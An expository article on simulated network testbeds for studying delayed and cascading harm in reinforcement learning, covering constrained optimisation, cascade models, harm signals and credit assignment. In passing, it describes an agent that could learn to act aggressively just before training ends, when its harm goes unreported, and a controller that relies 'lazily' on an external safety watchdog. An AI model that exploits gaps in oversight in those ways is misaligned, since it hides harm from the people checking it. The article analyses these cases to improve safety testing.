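# Simulated Networks for Testing Delayed and Cascading Harms in Reinforcement Learning

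## What these testbeds are and why they are built

In reinforcement learning, a testbed is a simulated environment in which researchers examine how a learning system behaves. Some testbeds simulate a network, whose nodes may stand for people, computers or power stations, and a harm that spreads along its links and appears after a delay. Researchers use these testbeds to find out, before a learning system or the platform around it reaches the public, whether the system avoids such harm or the platform prevents it.

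Events in Britain in the summer of 2024 followed the pattern that these networks imitate. Within hours of the murders in Southport on 29 July, social media users were claiming that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker and sharing a name for him, which the police said the next day was wrong. Riots broke out across the UK over the following days, many of them aimed at mosques and migrants. *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, concluded that misleading and hateful messages drove the violence in part. The report's summary says that recommendation algorithms amplified these messages, but its introduction says only that they "seemingly" did so "in some cases". The committee asked for more research into how far these algorithms spread harm.

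In a version of the problem simple enough to simulate, a recommender (the software that decides which posts each user sees) promotes a post that provokes people. Clicks, replies and shares rise within minutes. Some of the people who share the post have contacts in a second community, and days later people there get hurt. The recommender's training data contain the clicks from the first hour and, at best, a complaint or police report from the following week, with nothing to connect the two.

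### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and reward. The environment's state at each step might include which users have seen a post and how long ago it appeared. The agent takes an action, such as showing the post to more people. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a numerical reward, such as the number of clicks. In many real systems the agent observes only part of the state; a recommender, for example, cannot observe what its users are thinking.

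The rule by which the agent picks actions from what it observes is its policy, written π. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes the agent weigh the future heavily, though even then a harm far enough away counts for little.

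That formula does not rule out harm. Researchers can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but they have to guess the right size. The common alternative is a constrained problem, in which the environment also emits a cost c at each step and the policy must keep its expected cumulative cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, sets d at 25 per episode and adds a cost when, for example, the robot hits an obstacle or exceeds a speed limit.

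To solve the constrained problem, many algorithms fold the limit back into the objective with a penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, training seeks

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and moving λ by a small step proportional to J_C(π) − d, never letting it fall below zero. The weight λ therefore rises when J_C(π) is above the limit d and falls when it is below.

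In an invented example, policy A earns a return of 100 at a cost of 30, policy B earns 95 at a cost of 20, and the cost limit is 25. When λ is 0, A scores 100 and B scores 95, so training favours A. Because A's cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, and once it passes 0.5, B scores higher. At λ = 2, A scores 90 and B scores 105. Training now favours B, whose cost is under the limit, so λ starts to fall.

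That last step matters a lot when harm arrives late. The weight responds to costs the environment has already reported, so it stays low while an unreported harm is under way and falls once reports stop. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026), a single-author preprint, models this fall as a penalty that decays toward a floor. Each step without a report multiplies the excess over the floor by at most β. If β is 0.98, less than 2% of the excess remains after 200 such steps.

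### What delay adds, and what cascades add

When a robot hits an obstacle, the penalty is immediate and the cause is obvious. When a signal is delayed, the agent faces a credit assignment problem: it must work out which earlier action caused the signal, and every action it took in between is a possible cause. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of delay on four simulated control tasks, using two algorithms that were then among the strongest. It delayed observations and actions by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. Delayed rewards did the least damage, and on most tasks performance fell markedly only as the delay neared 100 steps. Performance fell quickly on the hardest task, a walking humanoid, where it is less clear which movement earned the reward. The algorithms are now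 old, but the explanation does not depend on them, because an agent can tolerate a long delay when the action responsible is easy to identify.

In a recommender system, the signal that an action caused harm rarely arrives immediately. It may take weeks, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. In Hiremath's simulator, the harm delay D, the number of steps between a harmful activation and the resulting harm signal, is 50, so the agent receives no harm signal for the first 50 steps, whatever it does.

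Delay can also make a system unstable even when no one misjudges a cause. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated network of learning agents under a regulator whose crackdown at each step depends on the alarm level some steps earlier. The regulator may therefore crack down after an outbreak has passed, or fail to respond to a new one because the earlier alarm level was low. The researchers began with equations and worked up to a full network simulation. They found a link between delay and instability at every stage, although its size changed once the agents differed from one another and learned.

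Cascades would cause problems even if every report were instant. A cascade is a chain of activations or failures in which each one can cause others along the links of a network. In a simulated social network, for example, the agent chooses only where a post starts. The post then spreads from user to user by chance, and most of the people it harms are people the agent never selected. The same action in the same state can reach a few users one time and much of the network the next, so a single outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence about the action. The size of a cascade depends heavily on the branching factor, the average number of further nodes that one active node activates. When it is above 1, a cascade can grow large.

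When harm is both delayed and cascading, the agent learns long after it acts that nodes it did not choose were harmed, and it does not observe how the harm reached them.

### Why researchers simulate

Researchers may not deliberately harm people to study how harm spreads. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that even milder experiments on live platforms put users at risk and face ethical, legal and practical limits. Outside researchers also have limited access. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), they may help design an experiment that a platform runs, but the platform must approve every change and its own staff make the changes.

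Companies usually test changes to a service with A/B tests, in which they give two groups of users different versions and compare the groups. *PolicySim* (2026), which presents a simulated platform for testing interventions, argues that A/B tests show an intervention's effects only after deployment. If a harm takes weeks to appear, one group will already have suffered it by the time the company learns of it.

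Simulation also lets researchers identify what caused a harm. Nobody can rerun July 2024 with a different ranking algorithm to see whether the false claims would have spread as far. In Hiremath's simulator, the harm signal is a direct function of the nodes that were active in a designated sensitive region exactly 50 steps earlier, so the researcher knows the true cause and can check whether a method attributes the harm to the right nodes. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues more generally that live systems differ from one another in too many ways at once, whereas a simulator can produce two worlds that differ only where the researcher wants them to.

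A simulator can also run the same event twice. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulated computer network under attack, replays identically whenever the researcher supplies the same seed, the number that fixes all its random draws. A live platform changes during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a moderation campaign meant to do social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform became more engaging, an effect that outlasted the campaign. Repeating the campaign would have meant testing it on a different recommender.

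This advantage is weaker in simulations whose users are language models. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work that found the outcomes of such simulations can vary across repeated tests, so a second run may be more like a new sample than a copy of the first.

The drawback of this control is that the simulated users and links behave as the researcher assumed they would. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a critique of simulation research on recommenders, holds such studies to the standards of laboratory experiments and finds that varied approaches and poorly documented methods have made their results hard to interpret, generalise or replicate. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) recommends simulation as the best way to try out alternative platform designs, but says researchers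 must first measure how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

### The parts of a testbed

These testbeds have six parts: a network, a spreading rule, a harm signal, a set of actions, a protocol (the order of events in a test) and measures. Hiremath's has a simple version of each. *Risk-aware Flow Tuning for Collective Emotion in Social Media* (Wang, Hill and Herrmann, 2026) describes a more detailed testbed built from Twitter data on COVID-19 and mpox. Both use versions of the independent cascade, in which each newly active node gets one chance to activate each neighbour, with a fixed probability per link. Wang and colleagues let the platform's controls lower that probability during a run.

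| Part | Hiremath | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Random graphs of 50 to 1,000 nodes | Users linked by past retweets, replies and mentions |
| Spreading rule | Link probabilities drawn at random | Link probabilities estimated from logs, separately for each topic |
| Harm signal | Active nodes in the sensitive region, reported 50 steps later | Fall in a user's mood after exposure to negative posts, with a short lag |
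| Actions | Aggressive, moderate or conservative choice of starting nodes | Slow the spread; mix in corrective or more varied posts |
| Protocol | Same stimulus twice, with a pause between | Simulation, plus comparison with other policies on logged data |
| Measures | Size of the second cascade relative to the first; return kept | Peak rate of negative exposure; time above a risk threshold; polarisation |

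In the harm row, Hiremath's signal is crude and arrives very late, while Wang and colleagues' signal is fitted to data and arrives almost immediately. A testbed can be closer to a real platform in some parts than in others.

Researchers build these parts into four families of testbed:

- Abstract graphs, such as Hiremath's, consist of generated nodes and links that stand for no particular place.
- Physical networks include power grids, where one failed line shifts its load onto others, and computer networks such as the one in *NetForge RL*.
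- Epidemic models pass an infection from person to person, and cases come to light some time after the contacts that caused them.
- Simulated social platforms have accounts, links between them and a feed, with users that follow statistical rules or, as in *PolicySim*, run on language models.

### Testing the agent or testing the platform

A testbed can test either the agent or the platform. An agent test measures whether the learning system learns to avoid harm, and a platform test measures whether its surroundings prevent harm whatever it does. In everyday speech a recommender is part of its platform, but here the agent is the part that learns and chooses. The platform is whatever stands between a choice and its effect, such as limits on how many people may see a post, filters on which posts are eligible, or a log of past incidents used to set either.

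*CRAX* tests only the agent. The environment does not protect the robot from its own unsafe actions, so a low cost is due to the policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with seven safety methods on eight tasks and called a policy safe if its cost per episode stayed under the limit. No method performed best on every task.

Hiremath freezes the policy, so its parameters no longer update, and runs the same stimulus twice from the same starting point, erasing the agent's memory between runs. Only records held in the environment carry over. If the second cascade is reliably smaller than the first, the environment must have caused the reduction, because the agent retains nothing from the first run.

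Confusing the safety of an agent with the safety of its platform leads to bad conclusions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that when designers wrap a learned controller in a separate safety watchdog, training can produce a controller that "lazily" relies on the watchdog unless the controller takes account of the constraints itself. A test of the whole system would then show little harm, and the agent would look safe until someone moved it to a platform without the watchdog. Conversely, a well-behaved agent makes a platform without safeguards look safe, but that protection disappears when the company retrains the agent for engagement.

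The two kinds of test also lead to different remedies, since a developer would respond to a failed agent test by changing the training, while a company would respond to a failed platform test by changing the systems around the agent. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the recommender on X, proposes a platform change. It would add a gate that stops the system from treating certain predicted patterns of engagement as evidence of quality, without requiring the platform to decide which posts are true.

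Some studies are hard to classify as agent tests or platform tests, and then it helps to ask what the researchers kept fixed. Wang and colleagues train a platform's controller to adjust how fast posts spread, while a Lagrangian penalty keeps engagement above a minimum. They hold the underlying link probabilities constant and let the policy learn, so theirs is an agent test, even though the agent is the platform's own safety layer. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* has no reinforcement learner. The researchers change the volume, position and source of news posts in a simulated feed and record whether engagement with those posts increases, which makes it a platform test with no delayed harm to detect.

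## How harm spreads inside the simulation

After the agent chooses where a cascade starts, a spreading rule determines, from the currently active nodes, the chance that each other node becomes active next. Four kinds of rule recur in this literature, and they differ in how large cascades grow, how long they last and whether cutting a link helps.

### One chance per link

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) gave the usual statement of the independent cascade in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. They wanted to know which few customers should get free samples so that word of mouth would spread a product furthest. When a node u becomes active at one time step, it gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour v, and succeeds with probability p_uv. If it succeeds, v becomes active at the next step. The cascade ends when no new node becomes active.

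Several active neighbours may try to activate the same node. Node v stays inactive only if all of them fail, so

P(v activates) = 1 − Π(1 − p_uv),

where the product runs over the active nodes u that link to v. With three such neighbours and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, all of them fail with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, and v activates with probability 0.72. The order of the attempts makes no difference.

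Because a cascade uses each link at most once, the simulator can also toss all the coins in advance. It keeps the links whose toss succeeded and deletes the others, and the final cascade is every node that the starting nodes can reach along the remaining links. Kempe and colleagues used this construction in their proofs, and researchers can use it in testing to compare two actions under the same coin tosses. The construction also shows that removing a link can never make an independent cascade larger.

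### Thresholds

Threshold rules model people who repeat a claim only after several of their contacts have done so. In the linear threshold rule, each node has a weight for each neighbour, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and a random threshold between 0 and 1. The node activates once the combined weight of its active neighbours reaches the threshold. Once the thresholds are set, the spread is deterministic.

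Other models fix the threshold, for instance at half the neighbours. A node with four neighbours then never activates when one of them is active and always activates when two are. Under an independent cascade with link probabilities of 0.29, one active neighbour would activate the node 29% of the time and two would do so about half the time. The difference affects whether a cascade can enter the sensitive region, the part of the network where activation counts as harm. If only one active node borders the region, the cascade can enter under the independent cascade model, but not if every node inside needs two active neighbours.

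Fixed thresholds are also harder to plan for. Kempe and colleagues proved that, for the independent cascade and for random thresholds, repeatedly adding the starting node that increases spread the most achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread. With fixed thresholds, no efficient method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread unless the conjecture P ≠ NP is false. An agent learning in a network with fixed thresholds may get no sign that it is close to a large cascade until one more starting node sets it off.

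Opinions can also shift gradually. In *Towards Effective Planning Strategies for Dynamic Opinion Networks*, Muppasani, Nag and colleagues (2024) trained reinforcement learners to contain misinformation in networks where each node holds an opinion between −1 and 1. A node with an opinion below −0.95 passes misinformation to its neighbours, and each exposure moves a neighbour's opinion toward the sender's by a fraction equal to the trust between them. At each step the learner picks a few exposed nodes to receive accurate information. A node whose opinion rises above 0.95 stops taking part.

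A trusted neighbour could flip an opinion in one step when trust was always 0 or 1, but needed several steps when trust was a fraction. For example, a neutral node that trusts a misinformed neighbour at 0.5 needs five exposures to cross the cut-off. On 50-node networks, with one correction per step, one of the better learners held misinformation to an average of 16% of nodes under all-or-nothing trust and 4.4% under fractional trust. The simulations began with one to three misinformed nodes, about 4% of the network, so misinformation barely spread under fractional trust. Much of that success was due to the spreading rule, which gave the learner more time.

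### Infection and recovery

In Kempe and colleagues' basic version of the independent cascade, active nodes stay active, so reach never falls. The susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) rule allows for patients recovering and people losing interest in posts. At each step, an infectious node infects each susceptible neighbour with probability q, then recovers with probability r. A recovered node can't catch the infection again or pass it on.

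The chance that the infection crosses a given link before the sender recovers is

q / (q + r − qr).

Suppose an infected node has a chance q = 0.1 of infecting a given neighbor at each step and a chance r = 0.2 of recovering. The chance that it infects that neighbor before recovering is 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36. This is well above 0.1 because the node stays infectious for five steps on average. If r = 1, every node recovers after one step and the chance is q, as in the independent cascade, except that nodes recover instead of staying active. In a common variant, recovered nodes become susceptible again, so the infection can circulate indefinitely.

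### Overload

A power line can fail because another line's failure overloads it. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 40 units and each has a capacity of 50. If one fails and customers still draw 120 units, the remaining two must carry 60 each, so they fail too.

If each of the three lines had carried 33 units, the two left after the first failure would have carried 49.5 each and held. At 34 units per line, they would have carried 51 each and failed. The two situations look almost the same before the first failure, and an agent that has never lost a line has no experience that would help it tell them apart.

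Cutting a link in a social graph with an independent cascade can only shrink the cascade, but cutting a line in a heavily loaded grid can start one. A policy that learned to contain rumours by cutting links would be dangerous if it controlled a grid. Splitting a lost line's load evenly among the surviving lines is a simplification. Grid simulators such as Grid2Op calculate the flows from the electrical properties of the network.

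### When a cascade takes off

In a contagion with branching factor m, one starting node activates m others on average, those activate m² between them, and so on. When m is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, counting the starting node, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

An m of 0.5 gives an average cascade of 2 nodes, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. The sum assumes that a cascade never reaches nodes that are already active, so it overstates the size in a small network. When m is above 1, the sum has no limit. Some cascades still die out by chance, and the others grow until they run short of inactive nodes.

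Kempe and colleagues ran independent cascades on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked if they had written a paper together. They averaged about ten co-authors each. When an activated physicist had a 1% chance of activating each co-author, m was very roughly 0.1. Each chosen starting node still activated about three others, because the method picks well-connected physicists. With a 10% chance, m was about 1 or a little more, and a single well-chosen node activated almost a quarter of the network.

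The number of links per node matters in the same way. Muppasani and colleagues took learners trained on 10-node networks and ran them on real ones, with one misinformed node at the start and one correction per step. With one learner, misinformation reached 18 nodes in a 34-member karate club (53%) and 19 in a 2,000-node citation network (just under 1%). It reached 114 nodes in a 250-node Facebook network, where people had about eleven links each, compared with three to five in the other two networks.

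### Hiremath's graph

In Hiremath's graphs, links run in one direction, and each node has three to five outgoing links, four on average. Each link has its own activation probability, drawn from a Beta(2,5) distribution, which peaks at 0.2 and averages 2/7, or about 0.286. The branching factor is therefore about 4 × 0.286 = 1.14.

Twenty stimuli represent pieces of content. Each has a fixed seed distribution, which sets the probability that its cascade starts from any given nodes. As Hiremath describes the rule, link probabilities are the same for every stimulus, so the stimuli differ only in where their cascades are likely to start. The sensitive region is a connected set of 15% to 25% of the nodes, or 38 to 62 nodes in a 250-node graph.

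The agent picks one of three strategies for choosing starting nodes. When it picks, it observes the time and a few statistics about the active nodes, such as their number, centre and spread, but not which nodes are active. It can therefore avoid the sensitive region only crudely.

At a branching factor of 1.14, the number of nodes the agent starts from strongly affects whether a cascade takes off. On a large graph with random links, a cascade from one starting node dies out early about seven times in ten. With five starting nodes, all five cascades die out early less than one time in five. A cascade that takes off reaches roughly a quarter of the graph, or 60 of 250 nodes. In such a testbed, a cautious policy reduces harm mainly by lowering the odds that a cascade takes off.

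These figures hold only before Hiremath rescales the link probabilities to make cascades comparable in size across graphs. The main text does not give the scaling factors, and small changes matter when the branching factor, m, is near 1. Multiplying every probability by 0.8 lowers m to 0.91, and a single starting node then leads to about 12 active nodes on average. Multiplying by 1.2 raises m to 1.37, and a cascade that takes off covers nearly half the graph.

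#### Do nodes switch off?

Hiremath writes that each active node activates its neighbours with the given probabilities. This description does not specify whether a node tries to activate each neighbour once or at every step, or whether it ever becomes inactive again.

Hiremath's results suggest that cascades usually stop well short of the whole graph. For systems without a safeguard, the peak of the second run divided by the peak of the first is near 1, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14. If active nodes tried to activate their neighbors at every step and never switched off, this ratio would be almost exactly 1 every time. A link of average strength fails ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, and the first run lasts 500 steps, so almost the whole graph would be active long before the end, whatever the agent did.

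In a true independent cascade, each link gets only one activation attempt, so the spread would stop early if the agent injected the stimulus only at the beginning. If the agent keeps adding starting nodes for 500 steps, active nodes accumulate unless they switch off. My best guess is that nodes switch off and can be activated again, but the published description does not make this clear.

If nodes stay active, one early mistake produces a harm signal at every step for the rest of the run, but if they switch off quickly, it produces a brief pulse of harm 50 steps later, which is much harder to connect to its cause.

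#### How are the links wired?

Hiremath also does not say which nodes link to which. Presumably each node picks its targets at random. In such a graph, *Diameter and Stationary Distribution of Random r-out Digraphs* (2015) gives the typical distance between two nodes as about log_r n, where n is the number of nodes and r the number of outgoing links. For 250 nodes and four links, that is about 4 hops. Hiremath reports a larger "containment radius" for 250-node graphs, which falls from 16.9 hops to 8.4 when the platform's safeguard is on, but the main text does not define the term.

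The cascade radius of 16.9 may be due to local links. The agent observes the centre of the active nodes, which makes most sense if nodes have positions. On a 16 by 16 square grid, with each node linked to its nearest neighbours, two random nodes are nearly 11 hops apart on average, so a radius of 16.9 would not be unusual. Alternatively, the radius may count steps along the actual chain of activations. Only about 1.14 links per node succeed, so a cascade often reaches a node by a long route even where a short one exists.

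The wiring affects how hard it is to protect the sensitive region. If the region holds a fifth of the nodes and links are random, about 59% of the nodes outside it link directly into it (1 − 0.8⁴). On the grid, a compact block of 49 nodes touches only 28 of the 207 nodes outside it, or 14%. A safeguard that steers cascades away from the region therefore has far fewer entry points to monitor on the grid, and a good result there might not hold on a randomly wired graph. Real social networks have both close-knit groups and long-range links.

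### Reach is not harm

If harm always rose and fell with reach, a testbed could not distinguish an agent that avoids harm from one that does less of everything. Counting harm only in a sensitive region of the network separates harm from reach. A cascade of 15 nodes inside the region then causes substantial harm, while a cascade of 40 nodes outside it causes none. Kempe and colleagues had already allowed for this by giving each node a weight for how much its activation matters. A sensitive region is the special case in which nodes inside it have weight 1 and all others have weight 0.

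In Zahoor, Bashir and Gillani (2026), in *From Propagation to Protection*, harm depends on who the people are, and it comes from too little spread. Their networks have friendly and hostile links. Each person has a level of awareness, between −1 and 1, of a protective message such as a safety recall. At each step the person combines the influence of friendly and hostile neighbours, giving the hostile ones more weight the more hostile links the person has. If the result passes a personal threshold, awareness moves toward it. Otherwise awareness fades. The total harm at the end is

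H = Σ wᵢ · max(0, bᵢ − xᵢ)ᵏ,

where xᵢ is person i's awareness, bᵢ the level that person needs, wᵢ the person's vulnerability, and k a number of at least 1.

Zahoor and colleagues chose starting nodes in two ways, once to maximise spread and once to minimise harm (H), on one synthetic network and five real ones. The first method activated more nodes, by a small margin on the smaller networks and a wide one on the two largest, but its harm reduction levelled off at about 50% to 65% on most networks. The second method reduced harm more at every number of starting nodes on every network. It removed nearly all the harm on three of the smaller networks with 10 to 15 starting nodes, and 81% on the largest, the 131,828 users of the review site Epinions, with 20.

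The ranking is expected, since a method should do well on the measure it optimises. The size of the gap is more informative because it shows how much protection a campaign can lose by aiming at the wrong target. But the vulnerabilities and required levels come from the pattern of links, and nobody observed who was hurt.

Zahoor and colleagues present the reversal of awareness as the main advance of their spreading rule, but this claim needs more caution. As printed, the rule adds a hostile neighbour's awareness with a positive sign, so a hostile neighbour who believes the message makes others believe it too. If every node starts at 0 or 1, no node's awareness can become negative. The reversals they report must depend on something else, perhaps nodes that started at −1 or a minus sign included in the link strengths.

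Even when the network and the people in it are fixed, the definition of harm can change which action is best. Zahoor and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable people, where harm is the sum of each person's shortfall raised to the power k. One campaign leaves both people short by 0.6, and another protects one fully and leaves the other short by 1. The second campaign is better when k = 1, because the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, but the first is better when k = 2, because they are 0.72 and 1.0. By choosing k, the testbed's designer decides how heavily to count one large shortfall against two smaller ones.

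### What the rules leave out

Under most of these rules people do not learn, so a user who shared a false claim and regretted it is just as likely to share it the next time. Kempe and colleagues describe a more general cascade in which a node's response depends on which neighbours have already tried to activate it. This can represent fatigue or growing conviction, but only within one cascade. Muppasani and colleagues list stubborn people and one-sided trust among the features they left for later work. The lack of learning matters most when researchers run the same stimulus twice. In Hiremath's graph without a safeguard, the rule makes the second cascade as large as the first on average. Real people who were hurt the first time might ignore the post, or they might be angrier and spread it further.

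The simulated links do not change either, whereas real people unfollow accounts that upset them and join groups that agree with them. Zahoor and colleagues name changing networks as future work. If every node in Hiremath's graph dropped one of its four links, the branching factor would fall from 1.14 to 0.86, and a cascade that could have spread widely would average about 7 nodes. If users replaced the lost links with links to like-minded people, overall reach might hardly change while harm became concentrated in one community.

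Content also changes as it spreads. People reword a rumour, crop a picture or add a name, and some versions spread better than the original. Suppose a post has a branching factor of 0.8, and one in ten reposts is a new version with a branching factor of 1.6. Each cascade of the original then produces about 0.29 new versions on average. Most cascades stay small and look harmless, but after a few dozen such posts, a version that can take off has almost certainly appeared. A testbed whose stimuli never change would rate the original as safe.

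## How the harm signal is delayed and traced to its cause

A harm signal may arrive long after the action that caused the harm, either because people report the harm late or because the damage takes time to build up.

### Late reports and slow damage

A harm signal can arrive late because the report is slow or because the harm itself takes time to develop. If a false rumour gets a man beaten up on a Tuesday and the police tell the platform three weeks later, the harm was over on Tuesday and faster reporting would help. If a teenager sees extreme dieting posts every day for three months and then falls ill, faster reporting would not help, because in the first month there was no illness to report. But a platform that can measure the damage as it builds up still has time to prevent the worst of it.

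Hiremath simulates only late reports, always with a 50-step delay. If a cascade starts at step 0, enters the region at step 8 and leaves it at step 20, the harm signals run from step 58 to about step 70. An agent that turned cautious at the first signal would receive a dozen more while behaving well. If it attributes harm to recent actions, it would then associate the harm with its caution.

Other testbeds have slow damage. In Muppasani and colleagues' opinion networks, for example, a node that only partly trusts its neighbour takes several exposures to change its opinion. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) train simulated robots under a hidden limit. Each unsafe step adds 1 to a total, and a run counts as a violation once the total passes 25. The 26th unsafe step triggers the violation, but each of the 25 before it contributed just as much, so even an instant report would not show which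 step to penalise.

### What a 50-step delay does to learning

Discounting shrinks a harm that lies k steps ahead by a factor of γᵏ. For a delay of 50 steps, the choice of γ makes an enormous difference:

| Discount factor γ | Weight of a harm 50 steps away | One-off harm that cancels an immediate reward of 1 | Direct weight in the advantage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 0.047 |
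| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 194 | 0.0004 |

Hiremath's harm signal never exceeds 1 per step, so with a low discount factor γ, a delayed signal can count for almost nothing. A signal that began 50 steps from now and stayed at 1 forever would have a discounted total of about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and about 60 at γ = 0.99. A large penalty weight could compensate, but it would magnify any harm that arrives early by the same factor. Hiremath's main text does not give the discount factor, so a reader cannot work out how much the harm signal counted in training.

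The last column of the table shows a further loss, which comes from the training algorithm. Hiremath and Low and colleagues both use versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the discounted return V(x) from each state x. At each step it computes a surprise,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ),

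which is positive when things went better than the critic predicted. The credit for the action at step t, called the advantage estimate, adds up the surprises from that step on:

Aₜ = δₜ + (0.95γ)δₜ₊₁ + (0.95γ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The factor 0.95, which both papers use, reduces noise from distant steps. At γ = 0.99, the weight of a prediction error by the critic is multiplied by 0.9405 for each step between the error and the action. If a harm causes an error 50 steps after the action, that error counts toward the action at about 5% of its size. The 50 earlier errors have a combined weight of about 16, and most have nothing to do with the harm.

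A good critic can close much of this gap. Once it has learned that a cascade near the sensitive region leads to harm, its prediction drops as soon as the cascade moves there, and the resulting prediction error reaches the responsible action within a few steps. The harm then counts for 61% of its size rather than 5%. But the critic can use only what it observes, and Hiremath's agents do not observe pending harm signals, so a state with ten of them can look identical to a state with none.

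If training runs stopped at step 500, no signal would arrive for harm in the last 50 steps. Because the agent observes the time, it could learn to be aggressive just before the end. A testbed can prevent this by switching the stimulus off and letting the simulation run until the last signal is due. The 200-step pause in Hiremath's test is long enough for that, though the paper does not specify whether training runs included it.

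### A harm signal with a ceiling

Hiremath's signal at step t is

c̃ₜ = min(0.1 × nₜ₋₅₀, 1),

where nₜ₋₅₀ is the number of sensitive nodes that were active 50 steps earlier. Three active sensitive nodes give 0.3, ten give 1, and sixty also give 1.

A 250-node graph has 38 to 62 sensitive nodes, and the signal reaches its ceiling when between a sixth and a quarter of them are active. The number of active nodes needed to reach the ceiling is the same for every graph size. A 50-node graph has only about 8 to 12 sensitive nodes, so the signal tracks the harm over almost its full range. A 1,000-node graph has 150 to 250, so the signal reaches its ceiling when 4% to 7% of them are active and is close to being either off or at its maximum. Agents trained on graphs of different sizes therefore learn from different kinds of signal, even though the formula is the same.

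Above the ceiling, the agent's penalty depends only on how long the harm lasts. A cascade that keeps 60 sensitive nodes active for 10 steps does three times as much harm, counted in nodes times steps, as one that keeps 10 active for 20 steps. But the larger cascade's signals add up to 10 and the smaller one's to 20, so an agent trained on this signal would prefer the larger cascade.

A ceiling on the harm signal limits the damage that one wrong signal can do, and Hiremath lists bounded signals among the defences against faulty reports. The test measures also include an uncapped count of active sensitive nodes, so the evaluation can distinguish large outbreaks that receive the same training signal. A ceiling that scaled with the size of the region, or a signal that grew with the logarithm of the number of nodes, would keep most of the protection and still rank large harms correctly.

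### Who works out the cause

Hiremath's simulator assigns credit itself. It stores the set of active nodes at each step, and when a signal is due, it finds the sensitive nodes that were active 50 steps earlier and divides the blame equally among them. If four were active, the signal is 0.4 and each node gets 0.1. The signal is capped at 1, so if forty were active, each gets 0.025. A node in a large outbreak therefore gets less blame than a node in a small one, which matters because the platform forms a lasting record of harm only where blame builds up past a threshold.

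The lookup identifies only where the harm happened. It assigns no blame to the starting nodes the agent chose, unless they lie in the sensitive region, or to the node through which the cascade entered. This may be enough for a platform that only wants to keep cascades out of a vulnerable community, but not for one that wants to know which of its own decisions caused the harm.

Hiremath's paper also contains a more general rule, which blames whichever region the system is in when the signal arrives. With a 50-step delay, this rule blames the wrong region whenever the cascade has moved on. The experiments use the stored sets instead, but anyone who rebuilt the method from the general rule could easily penalise the wrong regions. Hiremath lists misplaced blame as a risk of the method because it would lead the platform to suppress harmless routes.

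With the stored sets, the simulator already contains the information that a real platform would find hardest to get: how long the delay is, who had seen the post by then, and which of those people were at risk. The experiments therefore test what a platform can do once it knows the cause, not whether an agent or a platform could discover it.

Two of the comparison agents try to learn from the late signal. One passes each cost back to earlier steps with fading weights. The other is a recurrent network that reads the last 50 observations, which puts the relevant observation at the edge of its window. Neither made the second cascade smaller than the first, but this is weak evidence about how well they traced the harm, because an agent that traced it perfectly would keep both cascades out of the sensitive region, and the second would still be about as large as the first.

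A researcher could test how much the protection depends on the correct delay by giving the simulator the wrong one, say 40 steps instead of 50. If nodes stay active once activated, looking back 40 steps would return nearly the same nodes as looking back 50, and the error would hardly matter. If nodes switch off after a few steps, the simulator would attribute the harm to different nodes.

### Methods that learn the attribution

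Researchers have studied delayed rewards for much longer than delayed harm. In 2019, Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER, a form of return redistribution. It trains a network to predict an episode's final return at each step, and credits the step with the change in the prediction. If the prediction rises from 2 to 9 when a player picks up a key, the pickup immediately receives a reward of 7, long before the player uses the key to open a door.

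Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, had the agent learn direct links between past states and present rewards. Their network predicts the reward at step t as

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)] + b(sₜ).

Here c(s) is the contribution that passing through state s makes to a later reward, g is a gate between 0 and 1 that opens when past states matter, and b is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone. After fitting the network, the researchers add c(s), the "synthetic return", to the agent's reward as soon as the agent enters s, however long the real reward takes to arrive.

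The researchers first tested synthetic returns on a chain of 17 states. The agent starts in the middle, makes ten moves left or right, and then receives a reward of 1 if it visited a trigger state seven places to the right. They set the discount factor to zero for the final transition, so ordinary learning could not pass the reward back to earlier moves. Agents with synthetic returns solved the task reliably, and agents without them failed. The paper gives a 0.8% chance of finding the trigger with random moves, but that is the chance that the first seven moves all go right. With ten moves available, the chance is about 2%.

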